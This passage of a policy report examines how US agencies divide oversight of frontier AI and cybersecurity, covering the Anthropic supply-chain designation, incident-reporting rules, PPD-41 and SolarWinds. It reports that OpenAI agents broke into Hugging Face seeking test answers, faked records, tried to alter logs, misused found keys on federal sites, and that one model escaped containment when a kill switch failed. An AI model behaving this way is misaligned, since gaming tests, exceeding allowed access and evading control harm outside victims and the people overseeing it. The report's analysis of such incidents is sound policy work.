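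Some of the evidence for this concern is weak. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not reach or change a model running on the department's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each version before using it. Testing is imperfect protection because any developer's model, not just Anthropic's, can behave well in tests and differently later.

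Anthropic's simplest argument, which its lawyer made to the appeals judges in May, is that the department could have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government replied in the California case that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That is a real problem, but the department could ban Claude in its contracts without calling the company a saboteur.

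The claim of urgency is also hard to believe. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still negotiating the day after the designation. The department may have needed time to replace Claude, but it could have heard Anthropic's side in the meantime.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, while Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels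 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

### How much leverage a purchaser has

Anthropic's agreement with the AI office was worth at most $100 million a year. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Most of the department's leverage therefore came from other companies' fear of losing military business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February announcements.

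The narrower designation can have a similar effect. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require this, but dropping the products may cost a contractor less than proving that no Claude-assisted work has reached a military system.

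The department used this leverage to remove a developer's restrictions. It could also use it to reduce catastrophic risk, for example by buying only from developers that report serious incidents, protect their model weights or share the results of dangerous-capability tests. It could write many such conditions into contracts without new legislation, though they would apply only to companies that want its business. Congress may limit the department's harsher tool, designation. In July a defense bill contained a ban on designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

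### One company, four agencies

| Date in 2026 | Agency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Defense Department | Designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| April | NSA | Begins using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports |
| Early June | Defense Department | Reaffirms the designation |
| June | CAISI | Tests Anthropic's newest model and its safeguards |
| June 12 | BIS | Requires a license before any foreigner can use the two newest models |
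| June 30 | BIS | Withdraws the last of those restrictions |

*US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports the June reaffirmation. Within about two weeks, the Pentagon repeated that it could not trust Anthropic's models and another department ruled that they were too powerful to share with foreigners.

These two positions are compatible, because a model can be an excellent hacking tool and still come from a supplier the military does not want to depend on. CAISI's testing is consistent with both positions.

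The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with the designation, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Lin thought the government's interest in Mythos was inconsistent with believing that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. The department can partly defend the inconsistency because the NSA's use was experimental, and a failed experiment does much less harm than a failed weapons system. But if the department could manage the risk of a secretly altered model in some of its most sensitive work, it could probably have managed that risk elsewhere with measures milder than a ban.

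The purchasing dispute also affected offices that test models for danger. After Trump's February post, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. Lin's ruling does not specify whether these covered the nuclear safeguard that the NNSA and Anthropic had built together. Commerce offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, three months before CAISI tested the company's newest model. Lin's March injunction had suspended Trump's order by then. Without the injunction, CAISI's staff might have had to ask whether testing a model counted as using it.

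## Homeland Security and the response to AI incidents

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, no federal law seems to have required OpenAI to tell the government. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, helps victims of hacking, but the department has almost no power over the companies that build AI models. In June 2026, Trump put the Treasury, not Homeland Security, in charge of the vulnerability clearinghouse.

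### What the department can order

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must follow under a 2014 law. In 2017 the department used one to make agencies remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It could presumably also order them to remove an AI agent that was misbehaving on federal networks. The order would not cover military or intelligence networks, and it would not stop the developer from running the model for everyone else.

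CISA offers private hospitals and power companies free help, such as scans for weaknesses and advice after an attack, but they can decline it. It can subpoena internet providers to find out who owns a vulnerable device in critical infrastructure, but it can't use that power to get an AI developer's logs.

The department also has a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which mainly helps state and local authorities detect nuclear, radiological and biological threats. The office wrote the 2024 report Biden ordered on AI and such weapons, but it has no power to compel AI developers to act. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed dissolving the office and dividing its work among other parts of the department.

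CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. The administration also asked Congress to cut CISA's budget from roughly $2.9 billion to $2.4 billion for fiscal 2026. Even after the departures, CISA had more than fifty times as many employees as CAISI could probably afford, so the government is much better staffed to respond to a hacked network than to test a model.

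CISA's leadership is less settled. The agency had an acting chief in November, when an internal memo set new priorities for senior leaders (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). Later that month, the White House said it was reorganizing its own cyber staff after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

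Biden's 2023 order had also given the department an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, on what developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. On January 20, 2025, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees, which emptied both the AI board and the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major breaches. The review board would have been an obvious choice to investigate what happened in July.

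### Section 2 of the June order

Section 2 of Trump's June 2026 order, as published in the Federal Register, gave CISA until July 2 to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defense of civilian agencies' systems, expand programs that offer AI-enabled defensive tools, and help states and infrastructure operators get such tools. Where appropriate, these tools include the powerful models that the NSA designates as covered. The order's examples of operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which could rarely afford this kind of help themselves.

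The Defense Department and the committee that oversees classified networks had the same 30 days to prioritize defending their own systems. The White House budget office had to look for existing grant money for people developing AI tools that find software flaws, and the government's personnel office had 60 days to expand its hiring of cyber specialists. These measures prepare for attacks, but Section 2 does not require developers to report incidents, and it assigns no one to respond when an AI system escapes control.

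The Treasury's clearinghouse is the most ambitious part of the section. Without coordination, a bank, a cloud company and a university might each use AI to scan the same open-source software and report the same flaw. The volunteer who maintains the software would then get three reports, perhaps among hundreds of others, many of them wrong. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scans and patches, check that a flaw is real, and decide how urgent it is.

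The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, Treasury manages it, and officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform for receiving reports. A White House official said the clearinghouse would search for flaws with closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In August, CISA and Treasury launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicates and supports validation (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). CISA therefore does at least some of the practical work on a project that Treasury leads.

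### Why Treasury?

Trump's order does not explain why Treasury is in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to giving a reason in the launch announcement from the White House (2026), where he spoke of safeguarding financial institutions and closing vulnerabilities. Other possible reasons are that Treasury is the government's main contact with banks on security, that big banks can afford to scan their software with AI early, and that Bessent had helped settle the June dispute over Anthropic's models. CISA's loss of staff may also have counted against it. These reasons are inferred, and the choice may have depended as much on Bessent's standing with the president as on any principle about which department should lead.

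CISA was a strong candidate for the job. It already kept a public catalog of flaws that attackers were exploiting, and in 2021 it helped coordinate the months-long effort to fix Log4j, a logging tool used in a huge number of commercial products. The AI Action Plan of 2025 had recommended that Homeland Security lead a new center for sharing information about AI threats. A water utility that discovers a flaw with an AI tool could now reasonably be unsure which department to report it to.

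The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and prioritize reports, but it gave no figures for flaws received or fixed. It also said the project used "existing authorities and resources", which means no new powers and apparently no new money. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in the project for deciding what to patch first. That judgment seems fair. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the people fixing them need to know which are most urgent.

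### Who heard about the July breach

According to Fortune (2026), the models entered Hugging Face's servers on July 9 during a test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards. They were looking for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had received warnings. In a September letter to Sam Altman, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, summarized later reports about the incident. They showed that agents first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, and that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. OpenAI let the evaluations continue each time. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and none alerted a human.

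People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that someone had notified the FBI of the hacking of Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Hugging Face, as the victim, most likely notified the bureau. It disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agent was responsible. The two companies were in official contact by about July 20, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, and OpenAI took responsibility the next day.

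Two days later, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). There is no public account of what the FBI did with the report it received or whether anyone told CISA.

On August 10, members of Congress asked OpenAI in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) whether it had rules for reporting such incidents to the authorities, and whether it had followed them. They also asked whether OpenAI had told CISA about the previously unknown flaws its models had found, since other users of the same software might still be exposed. OpenAI replied on August 31. Casar complained that the reply named no law enforcement body or government agency with which OpenAI had shared information.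 OpenAI may have told an agency without saying so, but a company under this much pressure would have had strong reason to mention it.

Companies notified each other about several other incidents that summer. On July 29 Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet through a mistake in the test set-up. The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI also said it was contacting the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had breached other organizations during security tests, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. These notices let the affected companies protect themselves, but no federal office was responsible for collecting them and noticing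 that similar incidents kept happening.

### Government websites and the September pause

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys and used them to reach government data, though they gathered only information that was already public. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents posted freely available information elsewhere online without being asked. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI had warned the agencies involved, but he did not say when. No law appears to have required OpenAI to warn them.

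The commission said nobody had accessed nonpublic information, and the Education Department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Federal agencies have to report security incidents on their own systems to CISA, so the Education Department would have had to report a real break-in, but OpenAI would not.

A different incident led OpenAI to pause training its most capable models. On September 20, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 until October 1. Condon's report, written at the time, dated the decision to September 25, hours after the disclosure about government websites.

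The public record identifies no federal agency that OpenAI told about the September 20 escape or that acted on it. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and concluded that it was safe to start again. Trump told reporters that weekend that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The government is least likely to hear about an AI escape that harms no outsider, because there is no victim to call the FBI and often no crime to report. Yet a near miss in which a developer's kill switch failed may reveal more about the danger than a break-in to someone else's servers.

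### State deadlines and the federal gap

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law on AI incidents | No general duty for developers | None | No statute |
| Federal cyber incident reporting law of 2022 | Infrastructure operators that suffer a serious attack, to CISA | 72 hours | Depends on a CISA rule, which the agency postponed from 2025 to 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
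| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of designated models, to the commerce secretary | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Introduced in the House on June 25, 2026 |

The 2022 federal law would not have required a report from OpenAI even if the rule had been finished, because the law applies to the organization that was attacked. It might have required one from Hugging Face, if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure.

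California's law does apply to developers, but it covers fewer events than the term "critical safety incidents" might suggest. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. According to Casar's letter, investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs, so the July breach might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute that. A report would go to a state emergency office, which may pass it to the federal government but does not have to.

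If OpenAI learned of the breach on July 16 and the event qualified for reporting, New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on July 19 and California's 15-day limit on July 31. Only New York's deadline would have required a report before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on July 21.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) before the Hugging Face breach. His announcement, on Capitol Releases, says the country has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an AI system. The bill would require reports about models that try to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access, among other behavior. It would also cover near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. The commerce secretary could fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of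 a violation.

The seven days would start when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened. If OpenAI's security alert of June 27 met that standard, its report would have been due on July 4, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A single alert may well not be enough for a reasonable belief, since security systems raise many false alarms. Still, this is the only rule in the table that might have brought the government in before the attack.

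The bill exempts behavior that a test was designed to provoke, if customers are not using the model and it would not behave similarly if they were. This exception is sensible because every good safety test would otherwise require paperwork. A developer could try to stretch the exception to cover an escape during a hacking test, though OpenAI had set out to measure hacking only inside the test environment.

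Agencies could use a report to respond to a danger but not to regulate or punish the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. That protection should make companies more candid, but a regulator would have to find independent evidence before acting against a developer that had admitted to a serious failure.

The bill would give Homeland Security little role. The commerce secretary could share reports with other agencies but would not have to. The secretary would have to notify six congressional committees, none of which is a homeland security committee. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), and will expire in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

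Voluntary reporting still has supporters. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents two years before the breaches. Such a hub would be quicker to set up than a mandatory one and might attract reports that a developer's lawyers would otherwise hold back. But by August 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought voluntary reports were not enough. At an event LawAI held with the think tank CSIS, he called for mandatory reporting, investigative powers, and a defined government response. The summer's events support his call for mandatory reporting, since the government's knowledge of them depended on victims and on what developers chose to publish.

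### Why loss of control belongs to no department

Most security agencies have a mission to counter an enemy, catch a criminal or protect a secret. The FBI looks for a suspect, the Defense Department prepares for foreign attack, the NNSA guards nuclear weapons information, and CISA defends networks against intruders. When a model leaves its developer's control, there may be no hostile person involved. Until the model breaks into an outside system, the incident is also confined to a private company's data center, which none of these agencies has a routine right to inspect.

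Criminal law fits badly for the same reason. Section 4 of the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires that someone intended the unauthorized access, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor could look for recklessness in how OpenAI ran the test, but that case would be much harder to make than one against a person who carried out the attack directly.

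Emergency management is the closest match for AI incidents because it covers events, such as floods, that no adversary caused. The Senate's investigation of the July breach is in a subcommittee that oversees disaster management, Axios reported in September. But disaster agencies deal with damage after it happens, and they lack the expertise to judge a model's behavior and the means to switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let Homeland Security intervene when a model takes risky actions that its developer did not intend.

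### "A fast hacker"

Many security specialists think the government already knows how to handle these attacks. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) draws on interviews with former officials and security executives at two hacking conferences in August. Most of them rejected the idea that autonomous agents had made the existing playbook obsolete. Leslie Nielsen of the security company Mimecast said an agent is "just a fast hacker at the end of the day". The agents in July stole credentials and moved from one connected system to another, as human hackers have done for decades.

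An organization attacked by a runaway AI agent can largely rely on its existing plans for cyberattacks. When intruders got into systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, in November, the bureau took some systems offline and brought in the FBI and CISA, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026). A bureau attacked by a runaway agent would want to do the same, and a second set of plans might only confuse people in an emergency.

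Responders following the playbook could still struggle to keep up with an AI incident. According to Axios, sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, so a response that starts with a meeting the next morning may come too late. The specialists also worried about federal systems. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the odds of a comparable federal incident at 70%. Her figure is a guess, and her company sells security products, but others pointed to the same aging networks and shared contractors. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, thought such an incident could begin with an agency's own authorized security test.

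The bigger weakness is in stopping the attack at its source. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its servers, and the FBI could help it investigate, but only OpenAI could shut down the evaluation that kept producing them, and OpenAI did not know it had to. A federal response plan for runaway agents would therefore need a quick way to identify whose model is attacking, and a contact at each developer who can be reached at night and has the authority to shut the model down. The government could arrange this with the large developers without waiting for Congress.

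## How the United States divided responsibility for cybersecurity

The government already has a response plan of this kind for ordinary cyberattacks. In 2016, President Obama assigned each part of the response to an agency, and Congress later created two offices to run or coordinate much of it. Agencies can now organize a joint response to a major attack within days. But both offices had only acting heads in late November 2026, and infrastructure operators still do not have to follow a 2022 law on reporting attacks.

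### The agencies and their limits

The NSA spies on foreign hackers and protects classified networks. Its director also leads Cyber Command, which has been a full combatant command since 2018. *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (Nakasone, 2021) describes Cyber Command's mission as planning and carrying out cyberspace operations worldwide. WITF (2021) reported that, by law, the NSA may collect intelligence abroad but not inside the United States.

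Inside the country, the FBI investigates attacks and can enter a private system with a warrant. In April 2021 a court let the FBI delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. CISA defends civilian agencies' networks and offers help to everyone else.

Each sector of critical infrastructure also has its own federal agency, such as the Energy Department for the power grid and Treasury for banks. These agencies' powers vary widely. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing authority over pipelines to order operators to report attacks. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for water systems, told states to check utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states and industry groups sued, an appeals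 court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it within months. Pipelines and water systems are both essential, so the difference in the agencies' powers has more to do with old statutes than with the level of danger.

### How the 2016 directive splits a response

In July 2016, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which divides the federal response to cyber incidents into three jobs that agencies do at the same time (White House, *Presidential Policy Directive*, 2016). His homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said in a speech at the time that the directive would help answer a question companies often asked, "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk).

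If ransomware spreads through a chain of hospitals, the FBI leads the *threat response*, which includes collecting evidence, identifying the attackers and trying to disrupt them. Homeland Security leads the *asset response*, which means helping the hospitals protect and restore their systems and looking for other organizations with the same weakness. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads *intelligence support*, which means putting together what the spy agencies know. The hospitals run their own recovery. When the victim is a federal agency, the government has a fourth job, managing the effects on the agency's work, and the agency does this itself.

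The agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety. White House committees can order a group, and any two agencies that regularly take part in cyber policy can request one. The government must form a group if an attack hits an infrastructure operator that it has listed because the operator's failure could be catastrophic.

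Obama gave the lead agencies no new power over companies or over each other. The directive requires whichever agency first learns of an incident to notify "other relevant" agencies rapidly, but lets that agency decide which ones are relevant.

*Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) named the White House cybersecurity coordinator as chair of the committee that oversees policy on cyber incidents. The coordinator's position existed only at the president's discretion, and John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, abolished it in May 2018.

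### The first repairs

Congress turned the National Protection and Programs Directorate, an office in the Department of Homeland Security, into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2018. The law made CISA a separate operating agency within the department and made its purpose much clearer, but gave it few new powers.

Congress also set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose members included lawmakers, senior officials and outside experts. In March 2020 it reported that the government was not organized to act quickly enough in cyberspace, because responsibility was scattered across agencies and the congressional committees that oversaw them. The commission made more than 80 recommendations, including a stronger CISA, a Senate-confirmed national cyber director, and a permanent cybersecurity committee in each chamber. Congress never created the committees,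 perhaps because the existing ones would have had to give up jurisdiction.

That September the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it unclear which White House official was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. It suggested that Congress designate one by law. The government still had no such official three months later, when it had to respond to one of the largest spying operations ever discovered on its networks.

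### SolarWinds: who knew what

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that organizations use to manage their networks. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the company's systems as early as January 2019. The intruders later hid malicious code in an Orion update, which went to about 18,000 organizations. They then broke further into the systems of a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies. The victims included the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury, which all now have a part in overseeing frontier AI.

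The Justice Department noticed a sign of the SolarWinds breach in late May 2020, about six months before the public learned of it. According to a WIRED report quoted by Schneier in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, the department saw a server with a trial copy of SolarWinds' Orion software communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. It brought in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a flaw in their code, and after some weeks they and the investigators stopped talking, according to the WIRED account excerpted in beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. The department didn't know that another security firm, Volexity, was investigating a very similar break-in elsewhere.

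Justice later told WIRED that it had notified CISA at the time. It had not notified the NSA, and an NSA spokesperson expressed frustration about this.

A private company, FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the breach on its own network. No law required it to tell CISA. FireEye announced on December 8 that hackers had stolen its testing tools, and on December 13 that they had come in through Orion. That night CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion. Three days later the FBI, CISA and the office of the director of national intelligence announced that they had formed a coordination group, as PPD-41 provided, with support from the NSA.

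### What the division of labor slowed

Before December, the clues were in several places, and nobody responsible for putting them together had all of them. The NSA was perhaps the agency most likely to recognize the work of Russian spies, though it might have missed the pattern too. It never got the chance, even though the Justice Department, which saw the odd traffic, was the FBI's parent and therefore the lead for threat response. CISA knew of Justice's case but did not see its importance, and it could not yet search another agency's network for intruders without that agency's permission.

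After December, the coordination group gave agencies a common forum, which GAO found useful. But officials told GAO that sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult. Agencies had also kept different amounts of network activity data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. In February 2021, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that the response lacked leadership and coordination. The White House replied that a deputy national security adviser was in charge.

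The government seems to have learned from this. When Microsoft reported in March 2021 that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email software, agencies formed a second group and worked more closely with private companies than before.

### What it did not explain

General Nakasone, who led the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in March 2021, "We can't see all of the dots." Foreign spies were using American servers and internet providers, where his agencies could not track them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that nobody had legal authority to monitor the Orion software update as SolarWinds sent it out, or any reason to suspect it.

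This is true of how the update reached its victims, but it explains only part of the failure. Every victim was free to monitor its own network. The Justice Department did so, noticed something wrong, and hired two leading security companies, which still failed to recognize what it meant. Homeland Security's main sensor system for agency networks also missed the intruders, largely because it searched for known patterns. A single cybersecurity department with all the agencies' powers could have made the same mistakes.

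Senators repeatedly invited Nakasone to make the case for wider domestic surveillance powers, but he declined, according to Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021).

It is still uncertain how much damage would have been prevented if the Justice Department's clue had been understood better. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 and told it to study SolarWinds first, but the board examined the Log4j software flaw instead.

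### A cyber director and a duty to report

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. The same act let CISA hunt for intruders on civilian agencies' networks without first asking the agencies for permission.

The director advises the president, coordinates cyber policy and can employ up to 75 people. The director also reviews departments' budget proposals and tells department heads and the White House budget office whether the proposals fit the national strategy. This review gives the director some influence over spending but no power to change a budget. The White House drug-control director has a stronger review power and can refuse to certify a department's drug budget as adequate.

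The new office had almost no money when its first director, Chris Inglis, started in July 2021. Congress provided $21 million that November.

The Colonial Pipeline attack exposed a different weakness five years after PPD-41, when the company called the FBI but not CISA. CISA's acting director told senators he doubted that the company would have contacted his agency if the FBI had not brought CISA in.

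In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Operators would have to tell CISA about a serious attack within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. The FBI's supporters had objected to sending the reports to CISA. Monaco, by then deputy attorney general, had said the bill would leave the bureau on the sidelines. The law requires CISA to share each report with the relevant agencies within 24 hours, which answers much of that objection if CISA does it reliably.

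None of this binds companies until CISA finishes a rule that defines who and what the law covers. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and estimated that it would apply to about 316,000 organizations. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The agency sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10.

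Many organizations that commented on the proposal wanted it to cover less and to match other federal reporting rules. Their complaint has some merit, because one incident at a utility can already require reports to several agencies with different deadlines (AMPYX CYBER, *CIRCIA Harmonization*, 2026). A shutdown of Homeland Security also disrupted CISA's schedule (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Still, a law that Congress passed partly because of SolarWinds has produced no compulsory reports in more than four and a half years.

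### The two offices in 2026

By September 2026, CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), which would replace about a quarter of the staff it lost in 2025. The agency has apparently had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. At his hearing on November 19, Trump's latest nominee, Michael LoSapio, refused to answer questions about who won the 2020 election, and two senators said they would place holds on his nomination (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

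National cyber director Sean Cairncross, whose job was to settle disagreements among departments, left the same day. Axios called his departure amicable and said he wanted to give the White House time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate. But *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he was fired, and *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reported that he had lost favor after clashing with other officials over AI security.

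Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting national cyber director, then decided to nominate her for the permanent job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in until the Senate confirms her, according to *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026). The NSA has to consult the cyber director when it designates AI models for review, so Clayton, who already leads the Super Intelligence Force, temporarily has a say in which models it designates.

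### Lessons for AI

An AI coordinator would need some influence over budgets and a basis in statute. One adviser eliminated the White House cybersecurity coordinator's job in 2018, but the national cyber director's office, which is established in statute, survived the change of president in 2025. Even so, the office has lacked a confirmed director for about a quarter of the time since Inglis started, including when the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by about a sixth in the spring of 2025. Advice on budgets does little good if nobody senior is there to give it, or if the president wants the cut. A power to reject inadequate budgets would be stronger, and an AI coordinator could use it to press Commerce to pay for more testing at CAISI.

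Departments can also agree on their response roles before an emergency. The three lead agencies did not have to argue about who would investigate SolarWinds and who would help the victims. PPD-41 could cover some AI incidents as written, because its definition of a cyber incident does not require a human attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would fit that definition, though it may not have been serious enough to count as significant. But none of the three jobs includes testing the model that caused the incident or getting its developer to shut it down. An AI version of the directive would need to assign those tasks too, probably giving the testing to CAISI or the NSA.

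Another of PPD-41's rules would work badly for AI. Agencies generally defer to the victim of an attack on whether to tell other companies and the public, which encourages victims to ask for help. If a model escapes inside its developer's own data center, the developer is both the only victim and the source of the danger, and has good reason to keep quiet.

Voluntary reporting leaves gaps, as the Colonial case showed. Mandatory reporting may not be enough either, because CISA received the Justice Department's clue and did not see what it meant. Whoever receives AI incident reports would need the right to ask developers follow-up questions and specialists who can compare the reports.

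The biggest difference between cybersecurity and frontier AI is the number of companies involved. CISA has spent years working out which of the country's network owners its rule should cover, but only a handful of American companies build the most capable models. A reporting rule for them could be much shorter, and officials could know every developer's security chief by name. The government could also examine each new frontier model before release, which would be impractical for ordinary software. But officials who depend on five or six companies for information may become reluctant to offend them.

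Warning the potential victims of AI-enabled attacks is more like the original cybersecurity problem. There are still many hospitals, banks and water utilities, and the agencies responsible for each sector are still the ones that know them. Open-weight models also make governing AI more like cybersecurity, because the government has no list of the people running them.

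## How the United States divided responsibility for biodefense

Biodefense means preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous outbreaks, whether they come from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. President Trump put the health secretary, and later the vice president, in charge of parts of it. In 2022 Congress created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy, but the office had no staff from mid-2025 until July 2026.

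### Why it resembles frontier AI

Hackers attack American networks every day, so cybersecurity agencies get constant practice. Severe pandemics usually come decades apart, and large biological attacks are even rarer, so an agency can neglect its share of biodefense for years before anyone notices. The same could happen with AI risk.

The work also crosses many departments. According to GAO, eight agencies sat on the committee that Trump set up in 2018 to carry out a national biodefense strategy. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pays for vaccines and oversees the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Agriculture Department deals with animal disease, and the Justice Department investigates attacks.

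No single agency gets the full benefit of what it spends on biodefense. If a disease-monitoring program costs $100 million and prevents $400 million of expected harm, spread evenly across the missions of eight agencies, each agency gains only $50 million. None has a reason to pay for the program alone, even though the country gets back four times its money. Testing an AI model for biological risk has the same problem, because hospitals, farmers and the military would all benefit from a test that only one agency pays for.

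Agencies don't always share what they know. Homeland Security's National Biosurveillance Integration Center is supposed to combine the government's information on outbreaks, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2015 that it had limited access to other agencies' data. GAO suggested that Congress could strengthen the center's powers or give its job to someone else.

### The search for one leader

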